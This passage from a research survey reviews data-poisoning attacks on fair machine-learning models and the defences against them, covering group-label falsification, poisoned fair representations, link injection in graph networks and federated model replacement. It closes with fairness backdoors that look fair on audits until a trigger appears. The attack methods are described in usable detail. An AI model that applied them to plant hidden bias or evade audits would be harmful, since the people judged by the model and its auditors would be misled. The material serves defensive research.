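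To raise that rate, the learner has to accept people who look like defaulters, 50 of whom really are defaulters. Accepting all of them lowers accuracy by 5 points. Lowering the larger group's rate to 83% instead would reduce accuracy by 7.5 points, and no mixture of the two reduces it by less than 5. About 1% poison therefore lowers accuracy by 5 points. Accepting the apparent defaulters still preserves equal opportunity among real applicants, because equal opportunity does not constrain how a lender treats defaulters.

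The square root comes from the worst size for the smaller group. If the group's share is below about √α, the learner can sacrifice accuracy on the whole group and lose at most that share in overall accuracy. If the share is larger, the attacker cannot move the group's true-positive rate by much more than √α, provided that repayers make up a reasonable fraction of each group. The example uses the worst case, a group of 10% and an α of about 1%.

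Under equalized odds, the learner can use neither response. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people belong to the smaller group, 5 of those 10 are repayers, and the attacker adds a copy of each of the 10 with the opposite label. Repayers and defaulters in that group now look identical, so any classifier accepts both at the same rate. Equalized odds then requires it to accept the larger group's repayers and defaulters at the same rate too. If half of the larger group repays, the classifier is wrong about half of its 990 members. Allowing the groups' error rates to differ by 0.1 would reduce the error in the larger group only from 50% to 40%.

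Calibration avoids the constant loss because it does not tie the groups' scores together. If poisoned data changes the repayment rate among people with a certain score in the smaller group, the learner can give those people a new score without changing the larger group's scores. Blum and colleagues assume that the learner can choose new score values after the attack. If the rule also requires both groups to receive each score equally often, the constant loss returns.

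### What the two papers measure

Blum and colleagues present their result for demographic parity as a more optimistic answer to Konstantinov and Lampert, but the two papers measure fairness on different data. Blum and colleagues require a classifier to have no gap on the corrupted data and then measure how much accuracy it loses on clean data. Konstantinov and Lampert measure both error and unfairness on clean data.

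In the demographic parity example, the classifier has no gap on the training data after the correction and has lost little accuracy. Among real people, however, it accepts 67% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger, a gap of 0.17 that a theorem about accuracy does not limit.

Konstantinov and Lampert's learner returns a deterministic classifier that comes from a fixed set and does not use the sensitive attribute, whereas Blum and colleagues allow randomisation and separate rules for each group. Blum and colleagues also assume that the original set of classifiers contains a perfectly fair one, and they do not account for errors from limited samples.

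Blum and colleagues also describe the earlier paper as proving a constant loss of accuracy for both demographic parity and equal opportunity, but its lower bounds on error never exceed ε. The fairness gap, rather than the error, can reach its maximum. A constant loss of accuracy does arise under Blum and colleagues' own definition if the classifier must be deterministic. A single poisoned record can break an exact equality between two rates, and if the only other candidate accepts everyone, the learner has to return that one. Randomisation removes this problem because it lets the learner correct a small imbalance with a small change.

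### A learner built for falsified group records

The guarantees so far hold when an attacker can change anything in a random share of the records. Celis and colleagues study an attacker who examines the whole sample and picks which records to alter, but can change only the group recorded in each. Their learner has a guarantee about fairness on clean data.

An attacker who can choose which records to corrupt has an advantage. In the nasty noise model, the attacker can both choose the records and rewrite them completely. For ordinary learning with randomised predictions and an unknown population, Blanc proves that at a 1% noise rate the best achievable error is 1.5% under nasty noise, compared with about 0.5% under malicious noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) shows that a learner that withstands malicious noise and discards contradictory examples can be turned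 into one that withstands nasty noise at somewhat less than half the rate.

Celis and colleagues measure fairness by the disparate impact ratio, and the user asks for a ratio of at least τ. Their learner minimises error on the altered data under two conditions:

- The measured ratio must be at least τ × [(1 − η/λ) / (1 + η/λ)]², where η is the largest share of records the attacker may have altered.
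- In each recorded group, accepted people must make up at least λ − η of the whole sample.

Both formulas leave out a small allowance for sampling error. The constant λ comes from the paper's main assumption that, under the best fair classifier, the accepted members of each group make up at least a share λ of the whole population. If the smallest group is 20% of the population and the classifier accepts at least half of every group, λ can be 0.1.

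The relaxed threshold in the first condition keeps the best fair classifier available even if the attacker has made it look unfair. The second condition removes classifiers whose ratio is easy to manipulate. If a classifier accepts only a handful of people in a group, relabelling a few records can make a very low ratio look high.

With enough data, the learner's error is within about 2η of the best fair classifier's, and its ratio on clean data falls short of τ by at most about 8ητ/(λ − 2η). For τ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the guaranteed ratio is 0.73 when an attacker alters 0.1% of the records (η = 0.001). At 1%, the bound on the shortfall is 0.8, so the formula gives no useful guarantee, but following the steps of the proof directly gives a guaranteed ratio of about 0.32.

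The learner accepts a measured ratio of 0.54 at that 1% rate, although the user asked for 0.8. With the same λ, the threshold would be 0.21 at the 3.2% rate that Jo and colleagues used, which would help explain why their attack succeeded against this learner.

Other algorithms share this weakness. Celis and colleagues prove that without a minimum such as λ, even a tiny share of altered records prevents any learner from giving a useful guarantee on accuracy and fairness together. With the minimum, no learner can guarantee an error closer than η to the best. A learner that guarantees a fairness shortfall much smaller than η/λ also cannot guarantee an error less than about 25 percentage points above the best. A version of their guarantee extends to nasty noise, where the attacker changes features and labels too.

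The experiments used two attackers. Each selects people in one group whom the best fair classifier rejects, choosing those furthest from the decision boundary, and records them as members of the other group. One attacker selects people who were correctly rejected, and the other selects people who were wrongly rejected. Both make the first group's acceptance rate look higher than it is.

In tests on COMPAS, gender was the sensitive attribute, 3.5% of records were altered, and the target ratio was 0.9. Under the first attacker, an unconstrained classifier had 67% accuracy and a ratio of 0.80 on clean test data. The new learner had 60% accuracy and a ratio of 0.92. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing had 65% accuracy and a ratio of 0.87, although it enforces equalized odds and not demographic parity. Under the second attacker, the new learner did better than post-processing on both measures,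 with 61% accuracy and a ratio of 0.91 compared with 58% and 0.83.

The learner therefore met its target, but its accuracy was 60%, not far above the 53% to 55% that a constant prediction achieves on versions of this dataset. The synthetic data was an easy case because the unconstrained classifier already met the target. With 5% of records altered, the learner kept 99.9% accuracy at a ratio of 0.80, while a learner designed for random errors in group records fell to 79.9%.

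### A clean reference set

All of these limits assume that the learner has a single dataset of unknown quality. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that a small trusted dataset can help a great deal, and *FR-Train* relies on one for its defence.

Roh and colleagues, who designed it, train a classifier against two other models called discriminators. The fairness discriminator tries to guess a person's group from the classifier's prediction. The robustness discriminator receives records of two kinds, training records with the classifier's predictions and clean validation records with their true labels, and tries to tell which is which. The classifier minimises

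prediction loss + λ₁ I(group; prediction) + λ₂ I(source; record with its prediction or label)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Roh and colleagues prove that the best possible discriminator's score equals the mutual information, apart from a constant, so they can train a discriminator to estimate it. If the prediction reveals nothing about the group, the classifier satisfies demographic parity. If the discriminator cannot separate the two sources, the predictions on the training data follow the same pattern as the clean labels. The robustness discriminator's output also becomes a weight on each training record, so that records that look poisoned count for less.

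In the tests, an attacker flipped labels in one group, up to 10% of the training data, to reduce accuracy as much as possible. For COMPAS and Adult, the clean set was 5% of the size of the training data. The tests also included three fair learners that did not use the clean set: Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint; Label Bias Correction, which reweights training records; and Adversarial Debiasing, which has a fairness discriminator but no robustness discriminator. Each entry gives test accuracy, then the disparate impact ratio between the sexes, where 1 means equal acceptance rates.

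| Method | COMPAS, clean | COMPAS, poisoned | Adult, clean | Adult, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance constraint | 68.2%, 0.78 | 61.2%, 0.79 | 82.6%, 0.83 | 80.1%, 0.74 |
| Label Bias Correction | 67.1%, 0.87 | 67.1%, 0.84 | 82.5%, 0.83 | 79.2%, 0.76 |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 68.0%, 0.85 | 57.0%, 0.81 | 76.7%, 0.85 | 56.3%, 0.76 |
| *FR-Train* | 67.6%, 0.84 | 67.0%, 0.85 | 82.4%, 0.83 | 80.9%, 0.85 |

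The new method lost little accuracy and no fairness. On COMPAS, though, Label Bias Correction did about as well without clean data. The table also somewhat overstates the new method's accuracy. When Roh and colleagues repeated the poisoned runs with ten random seeds, the method's accuracy averaged 65.3% on COMPAS, below Label Bias Correction, and 79.6% on Adult, slightly below the covariance constraint. The new method was still much fairer than the constraint on Adult, with an average ratio of 0.87.

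The clean data alone were not enough. When Roh and colleagues used them to clean up the training data before applying the covariance constraint, accuracy on poisoned synthetic data fell to 53%, compared with 76% for the constraint alone. On poisoned COMPAS data, removing the robustness discriminator from their method lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 58.0%, and removing only the record weights lowered it to 62.4%.

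Verifying every record in a clean set is expensive. Roh and colleagues paid online workers 3 cents an answer to guess the labels from the features, and averaged up to 11 answers for each record. Accuracy with these imperfect labels was within half a point of accuracy with the true labels, but the disparate impact ratio on COMPAS was 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the true labels. On synthetic data, a 5% clean set was sufficient, while a 0.1% clean set did harm unless they reduced the weight λ₂.

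The attacker in all these tests aimed to lower accuracy. Attacks on fairness are a harder test, and Jo and colleagues' attack on group labels widened the method's fairness gap. The method's protection also depends on keeping the attacker away from the clean set. If that set's labels are crowdsourced, the workers' biases could enter the data that the learner treats as correct.

### Recent certificates and audits

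A certificate proves, for one dataset and one trained model, that no manipulation within a stated budget could have produced a certain kind of harm. This is a stronger defence than good results against known attacks. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact certificates for standard training procedures. It addresses poisoning in general, such as attacks that reduce performance or make a model misclassify chosen inputs. To certify group fairness, a method would have to bound the gap between groups over every permitted version of the training data.

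Certificates that deal with biased labels exist for simpler models (decision trees, nearest neighbours and linear regression) but do not apply directly to neural networks, according to *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026). These certificates prove that a given person would have received the same decision even if some of the training labels had been different. A model could pass this test for many people and still have a large gap between groups.

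For neural networks, Kim and colleagues offer an audit instead. Checking every combination of label flips is infeasible, since there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 10,000. Their method ranks the training labels by their likely influence on one person's prediction, using a linear approximation and a measure of how similarly the network processes each training record and that person's record. It then flips the top-ranked labels one at a time, retraining the network after each flip, and stops if the prediction changes.

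The audit covered over 1,100 cases from seven datasets common in fairness research, and it usually had to flip only a few labels to change a prediction. It found these flips through its own search and did not use any of the poisoning attacks on group fairness. A changed prediction proves that the decision depended on those labels. If the search finds nothing, the decision may still be fragile, because the ranking can miss a combination of labels that would have changed it.

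Federated training needs different defences because the server that combines participants' updates cannot inspect their data. *Fairis* therefore weights each participant by a fairness score.

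## Attacks on fair representations and on federated training (2022 to 2025)

Most earlier attacks targeted small classifiers that one organisation trained on one table of records. From 2022, researchers also attacked neural networks with fairness mechanisms, and models that many organisations train together. Predicting how a change in the data will affect the trained parameters is much harder for a neural network than for a small classifier. In joint training, an attacker can tamper with the parameters directly instead of changing the data.

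### Representations that should hide the group

With fair representation learning, a bank with many products can train a single neural network, the encoder, instead of a separate fair classifier for each product. The encoder turns each customer's features into a list of numbers z, called a representation. It should keep what is useful for prediction and remove whatever reveals the sensitive attribute S. The bank can then train a classifier on z for any current or future product.

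The usual measure of what z reveals is I(S; z), its mutual information with the group, a quantity of the kind that *FR-Train* also penalises. A classifier g that sees only z cannot reveal more about the group than z does:

I(S; z) ≥ I(S; g(z)) ≥ 0

If I(S; z) is zero, every such classifier therefore satisfies demographic parity.

*Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* presents an attack that raises I(S; z), the mutual information between the sensitive attribute S and the learned representation z, for a chosen set of people. The attacker alters the features of some training records but leaves their labels and recorded groups unchanged, so checking the labels and groups would not reveal the attack.

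Mutual information has no simple formula here, but it is at least H(S) minus the average loss of the best classifier that guesses S from z, where H(S) is the fixed uncertainty about a person's group. The easier the group is to guess, the higher this lower bound. Training a new guessing classifier for every candidate poison would be slow, so the attack maximises Fisher's discriminant score instead:

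s = (μ₀ − μ₁)ᵀ (Σ₀ + Σ₁ + cI)⁻¹ (μ₀ − μ₁)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each group's representations, I is the identity matrix, and the small constant c keeps the inverse stable. In one dimension and without c, the score is the squared distance between the group means divided by the sum of the variances. If both variances are 1, the score is 0.5 when the means are 1 apart and 8 when they are 4 apart.

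The score does not capture some of the information about group membership in z. It is zero for two groups with the same mean but different spreads, although a curved boundary could partly separate them. In the paper's tests, the score closely tracked the loss of a logistic regression that predicted the group, but logistic regression also relies on a straight boundary.

### Steering a network without solving the inner problem

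The gradient attacks on linear models relied on a convex training loss and its Hessian. For encoders, the attacker uses gradient matching, a technique from attacks on image classifiers:

1. Train the encoder on unaltered data, then hold its parameters θ fixed.
2. Compute the gradient of s with respect to θ, the direction of parameter change that separates the groups fastest.
3. Compute the training step that the poisoned records would cause, as a function of the changes to their features.
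4. Adjust those features until the training step points as nearly as possible in the direction from step 2.

The poison only has to push the parameters from θ in the direction the attacker wants, so the attacker does not compute where training will end. A penalty keeps the feature changes small and leaves many features unchanged, and each value must stay within the range seen in clean data.

The paper also derives a condition on the share of poisoned records, P/N:

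P/N ≥ b + αCσ² / (2n‖∇s‖²) + αC/2

where α is the learning rate, n the number of records in each training batch, σ the noise in the gradients, C a limit on how quickly the gradients change, and b a small constant. The paper calls this the minimal number of poisoned records. The proof shows only that a share this large is enough to raise s on average at each step, so a smaller share might also work. The formula does suggest a defence, since smaller batches increase the middle term.

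To connect the attack with demographic parity, the paper proves that

I(S; Ŷ) ≥ I(Ŷ; Y) − H(Y | S)

where H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the group is known. If the group nearly determines the label, an accurate classifier has to reveal the group. The bound is weak in less extreme cases. For the lender's 150 applicants, the predictions carry about 0.22 bits of information about the labels, while H(Y | S) is 0.97 bits. The right-hand side is then far below zero and guarantees nothing. A successful attack removes the assurance that every classifier trained on z will be fair, but it does not force any particular one to be unfair.

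### Results on four encoders

All four victim models had a fairness mechanism. CFAIR and CFAIR-EO train the encoder against a network trained to predict the group, while ICVAE-S and ICVAE-US penalise group information without using such a network. The main tests used the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and German Credit, with age. The attacker poisoned 5% to 15% of the training data.

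Over five runs, the attack made the group easier to guess from z and widened the demographic parity gap in most settings, with little effect on accuracy. Four versions of the anchoring attack, which flipped either labels or recorded groups, were less reliable. Against CFAIR on German Credit, only one of them worked at all three budgets.

The fairness mechanisms therefore failed, but the tests gave the attacker two advantages. The attacker optimised s for the same held-out people on whom the experiments measured the damage. The poison was also tailored to one network, which started from a fixed random seed and then trained on the poisoned data for another 20 epochs on Adult or 50 on German Credit. A bank that retrained from a different seed would get different parameters, and the experiments do not show whether the poison would still work.

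The defence tests on Adult varied the batch size from 256 to 1,024 records. Smaller batches weakened the attack, as measured by s, on three of the four encoders.

### Changing the links between people

A graph neural network classifies each person using their own features and those of the people they are linked to, for example on a social network. An attacker can therefore change predictions by adding or removing links. *Adversarial Inter-Group Link Injection Degrades the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced an attack that adds links between groups, and reported that it also worked on FairGNN and NIFTY, two graph neural networks designed to be fair.

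Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, re-tested that attack and proposed a stronger one. Their attacker does not know which fairness method the victim uses, so the surrogate's penalty must stand in for those of several methods. For this penalty, they chose the total variation between the two groups' distributions of predicted scores, which is the area between the two curves. Reducing this area to zero also reduces to zero the demographic parity gap and the other measures that common fair networks penalise.

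The attacker then scores each candidate link by how much flipping it (adding it if absent, removing it if present) would widen the surrogate's demographic parity gap, with a deduction for any change in prediction loss. The attacker flips the highest-scoring link, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The attacker could flip at most 5% of the links on the Facebook and Pokec social networks and 1% on a graph of credit customers.

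The table gives the demographic parity gap on test data, averaged over three runs. The regularised network adds a demographic parity penalty to its loss. FairGNN trains against a network that predicts group membership, and EDITS reduces bias in the graph before training.

| Data | Learner | No attack | Link injection | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Unprotected | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0.150 |
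| Facebook | Regularised | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.157 |
| Facebook | FairGNN | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.106 |
| Facebook | EDITS | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.062 |
| Pokec | Unprotected | 0.084 | 0.025 | 0.062 |
| Pokec | Regularised | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| Pokec | FairGNN | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.039 |
| Pokec | EDITS | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Credit | Unprotected | 0.106 | 0.186 | 0.109 |
| Credit | Regularised | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
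| Credit | FairGNN | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| Credit | EDITS | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.081 |

The 2022 attack narrowed the gap in five of its nine tests against fair networks, while the new attack widened it in all nine, though by very different amounts. On the Facebook graph, the regularised network ended up no fairer than the unprotected one. On the credit graph, all three fairness mechanisms still largely worked.

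Fair networks also resisted a modified version of Metattack, a gradient-based method designed to cause errors. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to target fairness instead. On Pokec, the adapted attack produced a fairness gap of 0.449 in the unprotected network, but no more than 0.061 in the fair ones.

### Poisoning a shared model

In federated learning, a server sends a model to several participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the new parameters. The server averages them, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and sends out the result for another round.

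Because the server never sees the data, a dishonest client can poison its records or simply return whatever parameters it likes. If its weight in the average is w, the current parameters are θ and it wants the shared model to become θ_goal, it can send

θ + (θ_goal − θ) / w

A client with a weight of 0.04 multiplies its intended change by 25, which cancels the averaging. The method works best late in training, when the honest clients' updates are small.

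Servers can protect the shared model with Byzantine-robust rules, which limit the influence of unusual updates when clients may send anything. Krum keeps the one update closest to its neighbours, the median rule takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops the extremes before averaging. Servers can also use fairness-aware methods to try to make the model fairer. FairFed, for example, lowers a client's weight when its local fairness gap is unusually far from the overall gap.

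Some methods called fair only equalise performance across clients, without regard to race or sex. These methods can create a vulnerability because, as Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *FairMean*, giving more weight to clients with high losses also gives more weight to a client whose labels are poisoned.

### Two attacks from 2024

In *EAB-FL*, Meerza and Liu (2024) hide the bias in parts of the network that matter little to overall accuracy. A malicious client first trains normally. It then picks the records from the privileged group that most harm predictions for the targeted group, and continues training on those alone. To limit the damage, one penalty discourages changes to neurons that are important for predictions about the privileged group, and another keeps the update close to the honest one.

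The table lists equal opportunity gaps under plain averaging and under two methods for fairness between demographic groups, FairFed and FedFB. Each participating client had a 10% chance of being malicious on the CelebA photographs and a 20% chance on Adult and the UTK Faces photographs.

| Data | Averaging, clean | Averaging, attacked | FairFed, clean | FairFed, attacked | FedFB, clean | FedFB, attacked |
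|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Adult | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| UTK Faces | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Under attack, both fair methods produced less fair models than plain averaging did without an attack. They still reduced the harm, because plain averaging produced even less fair models under attack. Accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. On CelebA, Krum rejected some poisoned updates, but the gap still exceeded 0.3 in most cases. Two detectors that look for dissimilar updates missed the attack.

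*PFAttack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed specifically to undo a fairness mechanism. The attacker could be a participant who wants to recover the accuracy lost to fairness. The attacking client trains a local model with no fairness rule and compares its acceptance rates with those of the shared model. If the shared model accepts more people from a group, the client retrains it with less weight on that group's favourable labels and more on its unfavourable ones. If the shared model accepts fewer, the client does the reverse.

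To replace the shared model, the attacker also needs to know its own weight w, which changes between rounds under rules like FairFed. It sends the biased model unscaled in one round, observes how far the shared model moves towards it, and uses that to calculate w for the next attempt.

Gao and colleagues used American census survey data with 51 clients, one for each state and the District of Columbia, and race as the sensitive attribute. They combined two client-side methods for reducing bias with two fairness-aware aggregation rules, one of them FairFed. A single attacker widened the demographic parity gap under all four combinations while accuracy improved, and ten attackers did no more damage than one. The median, trimmed mean and Krum did not stop the attack.

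All four mechanisms therefore failed, but the timing helped the attacker. The experiments had two training rounds of 20 communication rounds each, and the attacker acted in the last two communication rounds of the first training round. Gao and colleagues explain that honest clients could reverse the damage of an earlier attack, and acknowledge that such attacks often fade once the attacker stops.

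### The 2025 optimisation attack

Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, turn the constraints in Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method into a reward. The malicious client minimises

ℓ(w) − λM

where w now stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss, M measures unfairness and λ sets the strength of the attack. The client builds M as follows:

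1. Calculate each group's average prediction.
2. For each group, write two inequalities that limit how far its average may lie above or below that of the others.
3. Keep only the amounts by which the inequalities are broken.
4. Take the square root of the sum of their squares.

With two groups and no tolerance, M is √2 times the demographic parity gap, or about 0.40 for the lender's gap of 0.28. The attack also has a version for equalized odds. When M has no usable gradient, the client estimates one by changing the parameters slightly in both directions and comparing the results.

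The malicious client still minimises ℓ and the honest clients still train normally, which helps to preserve accuracy. In the main experiments, one or two of ten clients were malicious. The table gives the demographic parity gap on Adult, averaged over ten runs, with the records divided randomly among the clients.

| Aggregation | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
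| Plain averaging | 0.371 | 0.443 | 0.498 |
| Krum | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.389 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.353 | 0.384 | 0.390 |
| Median | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.425 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.432 |
| FairFed | 0.368 | 0.442 | 0.498 |
| FairTrade | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 |

The robust rules limited the damage from a second attacker, but the gap still widened. FairFed provided little protection even before the attack, when its gap was almost the same as plain averaging's. FairTrade trains each client under a fairness constraint and searches for a good balance between fairness and accuracy. Its gap more than doubled with one attacker and quadrupled with two, but remained far below that of plain averaging with no attacker.

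Kasyap and colleagues report that one malicious client increased bias by up to 90%. The figure comes from FairTrade on the KDD census data, where the demographic parity gap rose from 0.001 to 0.010. They divide the increase of 0.009 by the gap after the attack, but the usual calculation divides by the original gap and gives an increase of 900%. In absolute terms, the gap rose by less than one percentage point, and plain averaging without an attack had a gap of 0.150 on the same data.

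The claim about accuracy also needs qualification, because steady accuracy is little evidence that an attack would go unnoticed if the model was already less accurate than one that always predicts the same label. On Adult, the accuracy of plain averaging went from 70.8% to 72.4% under attack, but the dataset has three negative cases for every positive one, so always predicting the negative label would be right 75% of the time. With the records divided at random, every reported accuracy without an attack was below that of a constant prediction on four of the five datasets, unless the figures are balanced accuracies, which weight both labels equally.

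The attack was far stronger and easier to see when Kasyap and colleagues divided Adult by personal attributes instead of at random. Two malicious clients raised the gap under plain averaging from 0.314 to 0.986, while accuracy fell from 72.3% to 50.3%. FairTrade's gap rose only to 0.085, but its accuracy dropped from 75.3% to 57.8%.

They also re-tested Meerza and Liu's attack on randomly divided Adult data with one malicious client. Under plain averaging, the gap was 0.371 both with and without the attack. Meerza and Liu had used a larger share of attackers and divided the data less evenly, which may explain their much stronger results.

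### Weighting clients by their own fairness

*Fairis* tests FairFed against an attacker who exploits its weighting rule, and finds that doing so helps the attacker little. A biased client can gain weight by matching the overall fairness gap. On German Credit, this raised the attacker's weight from 0.342 to 0.349, but to match the honest clients, the attacker gave up about four-fifths of the disparity it could otherwise have caused. On Adult and a Taiwanese credit dataset, the attacker did not match the overall gap within 16 rounds.

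The proposed replacement gives client k a weight proportional to η − Fₖ, where Fₖ is that client's equal opportunity gap and η is slightly above 1. For η = 1.01 and three clients with gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the least fair client gets 18% of the weight instead of a third.

On the Taiwanese data, one attack lowered the malicious client's accuracy by about half a percentage point, too little for an accuracy check to catch. The new rule still cut that client's weight from 0.333 to 0.198. On Adult, attackers of the same strength got slightly more than a third of the weight, because the honest clients' models were even less fair. Reducing the malicious client's weight did not reliably make the honest clients' models fairer.

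The rule assumes that clients report their gaps truthfully, but even truthful reports can be misleading. Suppose one client has 99 repaying applicants from group 1 and one from group 0, and the model accepts them all. Another client has one from group 1 and 99 from group 0, and the model rejects them all. Each client reports an equal opportunity gap of zero, but across both clients, the model accepts 99% of repaying applicants in group 1 and 1% in group 0, a gap of 0.98. The experiments do not include FairTrade, which had held up best against the 2025 attack.

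### Bias that waits for a trigger

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or image pattern. In *Unfair Trojan*, Furth, Khreishah and colleagues (2025) describe a backdoor attack on fairness in federated learning, first presented in an earlier version in 2022. They report that it raises the demographic parity measure by up to 30% without a significant loss of accuracy. They do not say that this figure comes from a learner with a fairness mechanism, so it is not evidence that such a mechanism failed.

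Later backdoors are designed to pass fairness tests. In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) train a model that is accurate and fair on ordinary inputs but gives wrong answers for a chosen group when the trigger is present. The attack succeeded on the targeted groups more than 85% of the time on average. *Anchoring Bias* (2026) has the same aim for models that process both images and text, and measures disparity as the difference in accuracy between groups. An auditor who tested either kind of model on a representative sample of new people would find a small gap, unless the sample contained the trigger.
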